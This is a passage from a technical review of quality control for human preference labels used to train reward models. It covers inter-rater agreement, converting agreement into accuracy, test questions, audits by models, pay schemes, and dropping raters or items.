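| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters | Chat answers scored separately from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa of 0.39 |
| Yan and colleagues | Trained staff and outside raters | 209 pairs, a tie being its own label | 70% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students | 720 pairs, a tie being its own label | 59%; weighted kappa of 0.40 |

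It is tempting to read down the last column and rank the projects, but hardly any two rows measure the same thing.

The lowest percentages, from 2019, are for choices among four answers, where guessing gives 25%. After correcting for chance, the 61–62% agreement among Ziegler and colleagues becomes about 0.48, and the 73% among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers becomes 0.46. By this rough measure, researchers agreed among themselves about equally in the two projects, but raters agreed less in 2019. The 2019 rater figures of 38% and 46% become 0.17 and 0.28, compared with 0.44 for the raters of 2020. Ziegler and colleagues' main text describes 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and raters, but their detailed breakdown, which the table follows, lists them as agreement between pairs of raters.

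Stiennon and colleagues' most prominent agreement figures, 77% and 73%, come from pairs of summaries by a single model. They chose those pairs because researchers had labelled more of them than of any other kind. Across all raters and the whole training set, they estimated that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time on average. Their estimates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. That 20-point range within one project is wider than most of the gaps between projects.

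Stiennon and colleagues' own researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but around 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, but the researchers may also have just persuaded one another to change their answers, which would raise the agreement rate too.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without the screening test described earlier. Its members agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did, which suggests that agreement is not a reliable measure of rater quality.

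Some agreement figures come from data that has already been cleaned. The main public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 0.39 includes them. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, dropping the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement raises weighted kappa on the graded preferences from 0.43 to 0.72. They take this as evidence that the remaining data is of high quality, but much of the gain is automatic, because removing disagreements raises measured agreement whatever the quality of the labels.

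The Llama 2 range comes from evaluations of the finished model, not from the weekly batches that trained it. The tasks were similar, but the evaluations compared Meta's model with other companies' models, while later training batches mostly compared answers from versions of one model. Agreement on those batches could well have been lower.

### From agreement to accuracy

A team training a reward model would rather know how often a label is right. Under some strong assumptions, the agreement rate is enough to work this out. Suppose every pair has a better answer, every rater picks it with the same probability $p$, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

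$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed 72% of the time, which gives a $p$ of about 83%, so about one label in six would be wrong. That error rate is lower than 72% agreement may suggest, because two raters disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

The same project offers a way to check this. On some pairs, Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels to take the majority choice of three raters. If each is right 83% of the time, the majority is right with probability

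$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

A single rater agreed with the researchers on 72% of these pairs, the same rate at which raters agreed with each other, so the researchers' accuracy must also be about 83%. The majority and a researcher should then agree about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17), and the measured rate was 77%.

That is a good match, but other assumptions also fit. One is that a fifth of the pairs are toss-ups, on which everyone, including the researchers, is in effect choosing at random, and that people are right 87% of the time on the rest. Another is that people never make mistakes and all disagreement comes from toss-ups, which would then have to make up 56% of the pairs.

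| Assumption | Two raters agree | Majority of three agrees with a researcher | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally hard, raters 83% accurate | 72% | 78% | 17% |
| One pair in five a toss-up, raters 87% accurate on the rest | 72% | 77% | 10%, plus the toss-ups |
| 56% of pairs toss-ups, no mistakes on the rest | 72% | 72% | None |
| Measured by Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 77% | Unknown |

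In the measurement, asking more people helped, so the disagreements can't all be coin flips. The measurement doesn't determine which of the first two rows is right, the one with 17% of labels plainly wrong or the one with 10%.

Agreement rates also don't distinguish mistakes from minority preferences. If 17% of people prefer the less popular answer in every pair and nobody makes a mistake, the expected agreement rate is the same as if everyone had the same preferences but picked the wrong answer 17% of the time. "Accuracy" here therefore means the chance that a rater picks the answer a majority of similar people would pick. That definition may suit a team that wants its chat model to please the majority, but it doesn't suit a team that wants the model to be right about tax law.

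The assumption that raters make independent mistakes can be badly wrong. If all raters fall for the same trick on a fifth of pairs, such as a confident answer with invented references, they agree on all of those pairs. They then need to agree on only 65% of the other pairs to reach 72% overall, which implies an accuracy of 77% on the other pairs and 62% across the whole batch. The share of wrong labels is more than double what 72% agreement would imply if mistakes were independent.

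Comparing raters with one another and then with the researchers can expose such shared mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, raters agreed with the researchers as often as with one another. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers had trained the raters and may have shared their blind spots. The 2019 data looks worse. If two people each pick the best of four options with probability $p$, and their wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2/3$. By this formula, Ziegler and colleagues' raters would have been right on about 65% of Reddit summaries and the authors on about 77%, so a rater and an author should have agreed on about 52% of items. They agreed on 38%, give or take five points. The raters agreed with one another more than with the authors, as we would expect if the raters shared a standard that the authors didn't.

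That shared standard may not have been the liking for copied sentences described earlier, because the check covered only summaries from the initial model, which seldom copied. On the story continuations, the formula gives 47% and the measured rate was 44%, well within the margin of error. Raters can evidently share a bias on one task but not on another, even when the same company manages both.

The formula gives a range when the two sides may differ in skill. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. The raters were therefore right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, and about 75% of the time if both groups were equally accurate. So between 25% and 37% of the raters' labels would be wrong, still assuming independent mistakes and no ties. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points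 worse on it than on the full test set.

A reward model can match raters' choices more often than the raters match one another's, so agreement between raters is not a ceiling on the model's accuracy, though it is sometimes treated as one. If raters pick the better answer 83% of the time, they agree with one another 72% of the time, but a model that always identified the better answer would match them 83% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose labels trained them 72.4% of the time, and the choices of raters held out from training 69.6% of the time. Those figures are close to the raters' agreement with one another but probably somewhat below the best possible score.

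### Falling agreement with unchanged raters

As described earlier, Meta's raters marked more pairs as nearly equal as its policy improved, and called one answer "significantly better" less often. This shift can lower the agreement rate even if the raters are as good as before. Suppose raters pick the better answer 95% of the time on clear pairs and 55% of the time on near-ties. Two raters will then agree on about 90% of clear pairs and 50% of near-ties. If near-ties make up a quarter of an early batch and half of a later one, overall agreement falls from about 80% to 70%. A team with a 75% threshold would accept the first batch and reject the second.

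Meta also reported that its raters agreed more with each other, and with its reward model, when the two answers were distinct than when they were similar. On test pairs for helpfulness, the final reward model matched the rater's choice 81% of the time when the rater had called one answer "significantly better", 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% for the weakest option. In the final evaluation, agreement between raters, measured by AC2, was near the bottom of its range when the two models were evenly matched, as Llama 2's largest chat model and ChatGPT were, and near the top when one was clearly stronger.

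A team therefore can't tell from a falling agreement rate whether its raters are tiring or its policy is improving. One remedy is to report agreement separately for each strength of preference. If agreement on pairs that raters call significantly better drops from 90% to 80%, something has probably gone wrong with the raters, whatever the mix of pairs. This works only if raters use the scale consistently from week to week. Repeating stored pairs, as in the anchor comparisons described earlier, avoids that weakness because the difficulty of those pairs is fixed.

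A team can also raise its agreement rate by discarding near-ties, since the remaining comparisons are easier to agree on. Anthropic did this with the comparisons its raters marked at the weakest preference setting. But when a policy is already good, most of what is left to learn about it comes from near-ties, so discarding them may leave little useful data in later batches.

### Which disagreements are errors

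Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. They counted a pair as contested if annotators picked different winners, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or saw a tie. They attributed most disagreements to taste or unclear prompts. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting came next in HelpSteer2, at 32%. A pair could have several causes.

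The category closest to a labelling error covers answers that contain false statements or other faults. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asked how to find a generator of a group of numbers. One answer proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knew some number theory would have rejected it, but others could easily have found it convincing.

The shares given earlier imply that such faults contributed to disagreement on 5–6% of all pairs in either dataset, well below the 10–17% of wrong labels that the agreement formula gave for Reddit summaries. Part of the gap comes from the different task, and part from the method, which misses slips and hurried reading. It also misses false statements that every annotator overlooks, because they cause no disagreement. However, the 5–6% may include pairs where two annotators both noticed a fault but differed over how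 much it mattered, which is not an error by either.

The classification required judgment. Three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset by cause, and their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. This was higher than the annotators' agreement on preferences, but too low to draw firm conclusions from small differences between categories.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students judge the same answers twice. On one occasion the students compared two answers side by side. On another they rated each answer alone from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a preference from the ratings. A student's two verdicts were identical 60% of the time, compared with 59% for two different students who both compared the answers side by side. If a tie counts as agreeing with any verdict, students agreed with themselves 88% of the time and with each other 81%.

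If disagreement came mainly from stable differences in taste, people should agree with themselves much more than with others. Here they agreed with themselves only modestly more, which suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement comes from individuals being inconsistent. However, the test exaggerates how much people change their minds, because separate ratings and direct comparisons are different tasks that produce ties in different places.

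The students also strongly disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats, with an overlap of about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that very few pairs are ambiguous for everyone under every format. But each item had only two labels, and two students will often happen to agree on a pair that divides people in general. Three or four labels per item would have tested the conclusion much better.

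Given these results, Zhang and colleagues' account seems somewhat too generous to annotators. Length and formatting may well trigger most disagreements, but an annotator with no strong view on length can choose the longer response on Monday and the shorter one on Thursday. In the data, that looks the same as two annotators with opposite tastes.

### Audits by other models

Having people relabel a whole dataset is expensive, so some researchers use models instead. They run a chat model or several reward models over every pair and count a label as noise if the models rank the answer the rater rejected higher. Estimates of the share of noisy labels in Anthropic's public data from such audits range from about a quarter to 39%.

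The method assumes that when a model and a rater disagree, the model is right. Suppose that 17% of the labels are wrong and that the auditing model makes mistakes independently. A model that is right 88% of the time will disagree with 25% of the labels, and one that is right 67% of the time will disagree with 39%. Two auditing models of different accuracy could therefore produce the whole published range from the same set of labels.

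The range is also close to the 25–37% implied by the agreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers. This is some evidence that the data is noisier than Stiennon and colleagues' labels, but both methods treat the reference as correct, so on near-ties they will count about half of reasonable labels as mistakes.

Models handle near-ties particularly badly. Zhang and colleagues had a chat model judge pairs from MultiPref, using a prompt from a popular benchmark. It picked a winner in 74% of the contested pairs and 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed, so whether it picked a winner did not indicate whether people disagreed. It also picked a winner in 43% of the pairs that most annotators had called ties. For two large reward models, the gap between the scores of the two answers was no better than chance at identifying the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. An audit that relies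 on such scores will report differences in taste as errors.

Models also make systematic mistakes. Anthropic tested its own reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other answer was fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. If it had been used to audit labels, it would have marked a careful rater's label as noise and approved a careless one. When raters and the model make the same mistakes, which is likely if the model learned from similar labels, the data looks cleaner than it is.

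If the models tend to make the same errors, adding more of them to the audit helps less than adding more people, and five models that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than the students in their study did, and took this as a possible sign of shared bias.

Some evidence supports the method. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on labels from the company's raters, agreed with its researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This makes sense if many of the raters' mistakes were random, because training on thousands of labels averages those out. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to judge 85 pairs chosen mainly because their trained staff and outside raters had disagreed on them. It matched the staff 64% of the time and the outside raters 44%. On those pairs, GPT-4 agreed with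 the staff more often than the outside raters did, but not often enough to treat its judgments as correct answers.

Newer models make far fewer factual mistakes than GPT-4, so an audit that uses one should be better at catching labels that reward false statements. But the model would have no special authority on whether someone choosing a necklace wants 53 words of advice or 356. A more useful audit would have people recheck the pairs where the model's choice differs from the label, without seeing the raters' names or the model's choice. The share of these pairs where people agree with the model would give a team an estimate of its errors without assuming the model is right, though it would still miss mistakes that the model and the raters share.

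## Experiments on test questions, training and removing raters

Agreement figures describe existing labels but don't show whether a check improves them. To learn that, researchers have to change the check and keep the rest of the job the same, which they have seldom done for preference labels. The experiments that exist are small. Several of the more careful ones used related tasks, such as drawing boxes around faces in photographs or judging how well a simulated figure walks, so their results apply only partly to chat answers.

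### Real and instructed test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried two kinds of test question on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person picked the safer of two answers to each of nine risky requests, such as how to take weapons across a border. Two of the nine items were tests. For 45 people, the tests were ordinary pairs in which one answer was clearly safer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the request that identified it as an attention check and gave the answer to select. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both tests right.

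The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven items, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Kind of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues concluded that real tests separate good raters from poor ones better than instructed tests do. That is plausible, because a rater can pass an instructed test by skimming for the instruction. The researchers also chose the "correct" option at random, so one instructed test told people to pick an answer recommending hurtful posts about an ex-partner over an answer advising against them. Someone who compared the two answers carefully but overlooked the instruction in the last sentence of the request would have failed.

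People who passed the real tests got about 6.5 of the other seven questions right, and people who failed got about 5.7. This 11-point gap is probably genuine, but 90 people are too few to show that real tests beat instructed ones. The gaps for the two kinds of test differ by four points. Even if passers and failers were equally numerous, chance would typically move each gap by about four points and the difference between them by about five.

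The design also does not show whether tests or bonuses made anyone more careful, because no group worked without them. All nine items had clear answers, so a pass predicted accuracy on clear pairs but may be a much weaker predictor of accuracy on near-ties.

### How long a test has to be

Two test questions are too few to judge one rater. A rater who gets 95% of clear items right will miss at least one of two about 10% of the time, and a rater who clicks at random will get both right a quarter of the time.

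Suppose instead that a test has ten questions and a pass mark of seven. A rater who is right with probability $p$ passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

A careful rater who is right 80% of the time passes the test about 88% of the time, and a weak rater who is right 60% of the time passes about 38% of the time. Longer tests distinguish the two more reliably, but raters take longer to answer enough test questions. The table keeps the pass mark at 70% and assumes that 5% of a rater's items are test questions.

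| Test questions | Careful rater fails | Weak rater passes | Real labels delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 38% | 190 |
| 20 | 9% | 25% | 380 |
| 50 | 3% | 10% | 950 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2% | 1,900 |

A rater who labels 1,000 items a week will have answered ten tests by the end of the first day and fifty by the end of the week. A team that waits for fifty tests can't decide until the weekly batch closes, and waiting for a hundred takes another week. The team could decide sooner by putting more tests at the start. If a quarter of the first 200 items were tests, it would have fifty answers after a day and replace only 40 more real labels with tests, but it would need a larger stock of test questions.

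Clear-cut questions also shorten the wait. Suppose the weak rater in the table reads one item in three and guesses at the rest. On questions that a careful reader gets right 95% of the time, this rater will get about 65%. With ten such questions and a pass mark of nine, the careful rater fails about 9% of the time and the weak one passes about 9% of the time, down from 12% and 38%. Liu and colleagues also advise using test questions whose answers are certain. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred of them, since raters can more easily game a short list.

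Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite an older rule of thumb that the number of test questions each worker gets should be the square root of the number of labels the worker supplies. That is about 32 tests for 1,000 labels and ten for 100. The rule comes from tasks such as guessing a product's price, where the aim is to combine many people's estimates, so it doesn't establish how much evidence a team needs before dismissing a worker.

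Short tests can also mislead a team that is choosing which workers to keep. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) describes a simulation of 31 workers and 1,000 items with two possible labels. Each worker's reliability was estimated from ten control questions. One selection method accounted for the noise in those estimates, and another treated them as exact. The first method selected slightly fewer workers and produced slightly more accurate labels.

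### How raters come to recognise the tests

These calculations assume that raters treat test questions like any other item. That assumption becomes less reliable over successive rounds if the tests stay the same while the policy changes, as happened with the benchmark items of 2019.

Suppose a team took its tests from the first policy, whose answers were short and plain, so that 90% of the tests are plain pairs. In the first week, 90% of the real work is plain too, so a plain pair has only the base 5% chance of being a test. Some rounds later, the policy writes longer answers with headings and lists. When only 10% of real pairs are still plain, a plain pair has a 32% chance of being a test, and when 2% are, the chance is 70%. At that point, a rater who read plain pairs with care and skimmed everything else would be reading about 6% of the work properly, but would still do well on nine tests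 in ten. The rater need not be dishonest, since people naturally slow down for items that look unusual.

Repeating test questions has the same effect. With 50 test questions and 50 test slots a week, a rater will have seen most of the questions by the second week. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that when a small pool of test questions is reused, workers point them out to one another.

The obvious remedy is to write new tests every round from the current policy's answers, but a weekly schedule leaves experts little time for this. Liu and colleagues suggest running an existing reward model over the unlabelled batch and using the pairs on which it is most certain as tests. They tried this on six public datasets. On most of them, the model agreed with the existing labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The procedure takes minutes, and the tests come from the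 same batch as the real work.

Choosing test questions by the reward model's certainty has weaknesses in later rounds. The model was trained on older answers, so its certainty is least reliable on the newest ones. If it has learned its raters' tendency to prefer fluent falsehoods, it will be certain about the wrong answer, and the answer key will be wrong. Pairs the model is very certain about may also stand out in a batch made up mostly of near-ties, because one answer will be obviously bad. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts screen the model's candidates, which should catch wrong keys but would not make the remaining tests harder to spot.

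### Audits, repeated items and pay

Many comparisons have no known answer, so a team needs another way to check ordinary work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares expert audits, in which an expert independently labels some of the rater's items, with consistency checks, in which the rater unknowingly labels some items twice.

Their model of a rater is simple. With probability $\eta$, called the commitment level, the rater reads the item properly, and otherwise the rater flips a coin. A rater who reads properly behaves like a random member of the population, so if 70% of people would prefer answer A, the rater picks A with probability 70%. Averaged over many items, the rater and the expert agree with probability

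$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = \text{the average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer, and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert prefers it. The value of $c$ is close to 1 if everyone strongly prefers the same answers and close to 0 for near-ties. The consistency check uses the same formula with $c = 1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the share of items on which even a fully committed rater in effect guesses.

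The table applies the formula to a rater who reads every item and a rater who reads 80% of items. The last column gives the number of checked items needed to tell them apart with a 5% risk of misjudging either.

| Check | Reads everything | Reads 80% | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, pairs that split people 90 to 10 | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| Expert audit, pairs that split people 60 to 40 | 52% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
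| Repeated items, $\delta$ of 10% | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

On near-ties, a careful rater and an expert agree only slightly more often than chance, so an audit of close pairs gives almost no information about the rater's effort. Liu and colleagues estimated the spread of preferences in four public datasets and found that, on three of them, even an ideal audit would need 100 to 500 items per rater. They point out that if each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred of each rater's labels every week, and a company that could afford that could have the experts do the labelling instead.

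Repeated items look much cheaper and need no expert time. But this advantage depends on $\delta$ being small, and Liu and colleagues assume values for it in their comparison. Other evidence suggests that people are often inconsistent. The students described earlier gave identical verdicts on the same pair only 60% of the time, although they had changed formats in between and could also call a tie. In a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the same person's ratings of two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording of it. Ghafouri and colleagues say that such inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks.

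A consistency check also catches careless raters only if they answer randomly, and many probably don't. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either answer. Repeated items are therefore good at detecting random errors but nearly useless for detecting systematic ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15–20 repeats per person. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Twenty repeats will catch the worst raters. With a pass mark of 16 matches, a rater who clicks at random passes less than 1% of the time and a careful rater with a $\delta$ of 10% nearly always passes, but a rater who reads only 80% of items also passes about 86% of the time.

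The same checks can determine pay. Liu and colleagues model this as a game in which the company announces a payment rule and the rater, who dislikes both effort and uncertain income, chooses how carefully to work. Ideally, the company would observe effort directly and pay for exactly the right amount. It sees only $n$ checked items, so it does somewhat worse, and Liu and colleagues study how quickly this shortfall shrinks as $n$ grows.

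Under a bonus rule, the rater gets a fixed extra sum for passing the check. Under a linear rule, pay rises in proportion to the share of checked items that pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfalls shrink at these rates:

$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

$I$ measures how much one checked item reveals about the rater's effort, and it grows with $c$. Going from 10 to 100 checked items divides the shortfall by 10 under the linear rule but only by about 4.5 under the bonus rule. A rater well above the pass mark can ease off without much risk to the bonus, and the more items the company checks, the closer to the pass mark the rater can safely work. The linear rule has no pass mark, so every lapse lowers the rater's expected pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear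 rule.

This result concerns rates for large $n$, so it doesn't establish which rule is better with twenty checked items. It also assumes that careless raters flip a coin, but paying in proportion to consistency would reward people for adopting a simple rule such as choosing the longer answer. The Prolific experiment didn't test the theory, since everyone in it worked under the same bonus.

### Training, feedback and guidelines

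Evidence on pay from actual workers is mixed. Hettiachchi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around every face in photographs containing up to 14 faces. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They tried five standard remedies: paying more for images with more faces, paying bonuses after the task, splitting the task into smaller ones, having one worker improve on another's boxes, and giving test questions with immediate feedback. Only the test questions improved accuracy.

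They then found that testing workers with these questions both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality significantly better than doing either alone. Adding consequences, such as warnings and bonuses, helped further. The best version adjusted the amount of testing to each worker and sorted workers into tiers with different consequences. It improved accuracy by 7.5% over no feedback and by 5.7% over the basic feedback design, which implies that basic feedback alone improved accuracy by only about 2%. Bonuses therefore helped when combined with feedback, though they had not helped by themselves.

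Hettiachchi and colleagues review earlier studies that also found training helps. Across four kinds of task, including spam detection and judging the sentiment of a text, training improved performance by about 5% and cut the time taken by 40%. For complicated web searches, showing workers an expert's solution beforehand was effective training.

Feedback is least controversial when tasks have right answers, as most of these do. In a preference project, feedback shows raters what the researchers chose, and raters may learn the wrong lesson from it. In a study of judging search results, workers did best when the feedback questions were spread evenly across the possible labels, and the same researchers found that the choice of training examples can bias later answers. If the longer answer is correct in eight of ten training comparisons, raters could reasonably conclude that they should prefer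 longer answers, and they would all bring the same bias to the batch. Balancing the examples by length, tone and formatting would take very little effort.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a rare experiment on preference labels themselves. The researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons. For the first set, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the kind of task, how objective or controversial it was, what a good answer should have, and how to judge it. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which added search engines and leading chat models. The researchers then measured how each set of labels affected a partly trained reward model.

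All three sets improved the reward model. Adding the notes and guidelines raised its score by 1.1 points, and the researchers report a 3.2-point improvement from their curation process. They had first checked that the three sets of comparisons were about equally useful, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point improvement is well above what the choice of comparisons could produce, and the 1.1-point gain is about twice as large.

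The gain from tools may have more than one cause. An annotator who can look up the number of US presidential electors will stop rewarding confident mistakes about it. But an annotator who asks a chat model which answer is better may simply copy its choice, and a reward model trained on the resulting labels could score higher on benchmarks for that reason alone. The annotators may also have improved with practice as they moved from one set to another. Looking things up takes time, so a team on a short deadline would benefit less.

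The face-labelling results suggest that the gains from initial training fade, because training worked better when regular testing followed it. But that was a short online job, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained half of a group of preference raters and tracked both halves over several weekly batches. The long-running projects described earlier kept up their chat rooms and meetings throughout, so they don't show what would have happened if calibration had stopped. A team could test this with fairly little effort by having a random third of its raters skip the calibration session each week and comparing their results on stored pairs with those of the other raters.

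### Removing raters

Replacing a weak rater before the next batch is an easy decision if a better one is available. Deleting the labels the rater has already produced is harder to justify, because it also leaves less data.

If 80 of 100 raters are right 80% of the time and the other 20 are right 60% of the time, the ten-question test above would remove about ten of the careful raters and twelve of the weak ones. The batch would be 22% smaller, and the share of wrong labels would fall from 24% to 22%. Even a perfect test, which removed every weak rater and no careful ones, would only lower it to 20%.

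Results like this may explain why Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by leaving out labels from workers who agreed with them less often. Dropping low-confidence labels had made their reward model worse, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. Their raters had already passed paid training, and the lowest performers had left. The remaining weak raters were right more often than wrong, so their labels still carried information.

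The simulations in *Users as Annotators* produced the opposite result. The researchers simulated 400 users who each compared 50 pairs of answers. In one version, a fifth of the users paid attention to only 20% of items and the rest to nearly all. In another, attention varied smoothly from user to user. Dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive before training a chat model directly on the remaining labels raised the model's win rate against the untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main set-ups.

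The two results are compatible because many of the simulated users clicked almost randomly, unlike Stiennon and colleagues' raters. The researchers also found that dropping a small share of users worked best when most were attentive, while a stricter cut-off worked better when careless users were common.

The simulated method estimates a user's attentiveness from how often they pick the stronger model's answer, so it needs one of the two models to be stronger. When the same model wrote both answers, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing users according to their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. Weekly batches that compare answers from one policy, or from two recent versions of it, are close to this case.

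The simulation also does not test the most serious objection to removing people, that some of them may read carefully but have different preferences. Every attentive simulated user followed the same reward model, so only careless users could disagree. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look just like someone who wasn't reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues show that removing inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts when disagreement has other sources. In the harm ratings, they measured each rater's inconsistency by how widely the rater's scores varied within one theme, compared with random selections of the same rater's scores. The more inconsistent half rated requests as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and recorded whether a majority rated each request above 50. Filtering out inconsistent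 raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

The detailed results list 17 requests whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the headline figure is the sum of these, a team that kept only the more consistent half would have changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because replacing one panel of five with another flips close cases, and the simulation did not include a random half for comparison. The 13-point figure is the difference between the two groups, so dropping one group would move the overall average by about half that.

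The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because two requests on the theme of weapons can differ enormously in how dangerous they are. Someone who rates a question about storing a rifle at 10 and a request for bomb-making instructions at 95 is judging well, but the measure counts that difference as inconsistency. It may therefore have partly separated people who react to the theme from people who react to the details. Ghafouri and colleagues found a smooth range of inconsistency rather than a separate cluster of bad annotators, and background and personality predicted almost none of the variation. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and in this dataset it would also make the remaining group stricter. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

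Removing raters who often disagree with others can narrow the range of preferences in the labels without correcting any errors. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer longer answers, 30% prefer shorter ones, and everyone reads carefully. Two raters then agree 58% of the time. A rater who prefers short answers matches a randomly chosen colleague only about 30% of the time, so a team that dismisses anyone below 50% will dismiss all of them, and agreement will rise to 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the original labels would give the longer answer a score about 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. After the dismissals, the labels contain no evidence that anyone likes short answers, so training widens the score gap as far as it can, and the policy has a strong incentive to write needlessly long answers.

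Removing raters cleans the data when the evidence against them has nothing to do with taste, such as failing clear-cut tests, contradicting themselves on repeated items almost as often as if they chose at random, or submitting choices faster than anyone could read the answers. Low agreement with colleagues or researchers on ordinary pairs is weaker evidence, and on near-ties it is hardly evidence. When the evidence is mixed, a team can keep the labels but give them less weight in training, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest as a softer option. This would fit Stiennon and colleagues' finding that doubtful labels are still useful, though less so than good ones.

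### Removing items

Teams also discard comparisons on which raters disagree. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice by training simulated two-legged figures to stand, walk and run. Fifty people watched each pair of short videos and chose the better attempt, and the majority choice became the label. After the first round of 200 pairs, the researchers trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the lowest agreement. A score of 1 means a figure performed as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

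| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 that people agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 picked at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| The 100 that people agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the small difference on running was within the noise. Low-agreement pairs did worst on every task, so agreement carries some information about which pairs are useful. High-agreement pairs probably did worse than random ones because people agree most when one attempt is obviously better, and a reward model can't learn much about good walking from a hundred pairs like that. Selecting for agreement also had few mistakes to remove, since taking the majority of fifty people had already averaged out most of them.

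The later rounds give another reason not to treat agreement as a target. Chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Meanwhile, figures trained on human labels went from outperforming those trained on computer-generated labels to doing worse than them. The tasks are very different from chat, where answers tend to become harder to tell apart as the policy improves, so the rise in agreement may not carry over. Discarding the difficult pairs could well do more harm in chat.

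Researchers still commonly discard many items. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged outputs against written criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. Removing badly worded criteria fixes a fault in the question, but removing pairs without a consensus deletes both careless and honest disagreement, so the reward model never learns that people were divided.

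To find out why raters disagreed on the discarded pairs, a team can give a sample of them to new, carefully chosen raters who have plenty of time. If the new raters mostly agree on a pair, the original split came from haste or confusion, and the new labels can go into training. If they split again, the choice is a matter of taste, and the team should keep the pair with its divided votes so that the reward model learns to score the two answers about equally.

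## Evidence on deadlines and hurried judgments

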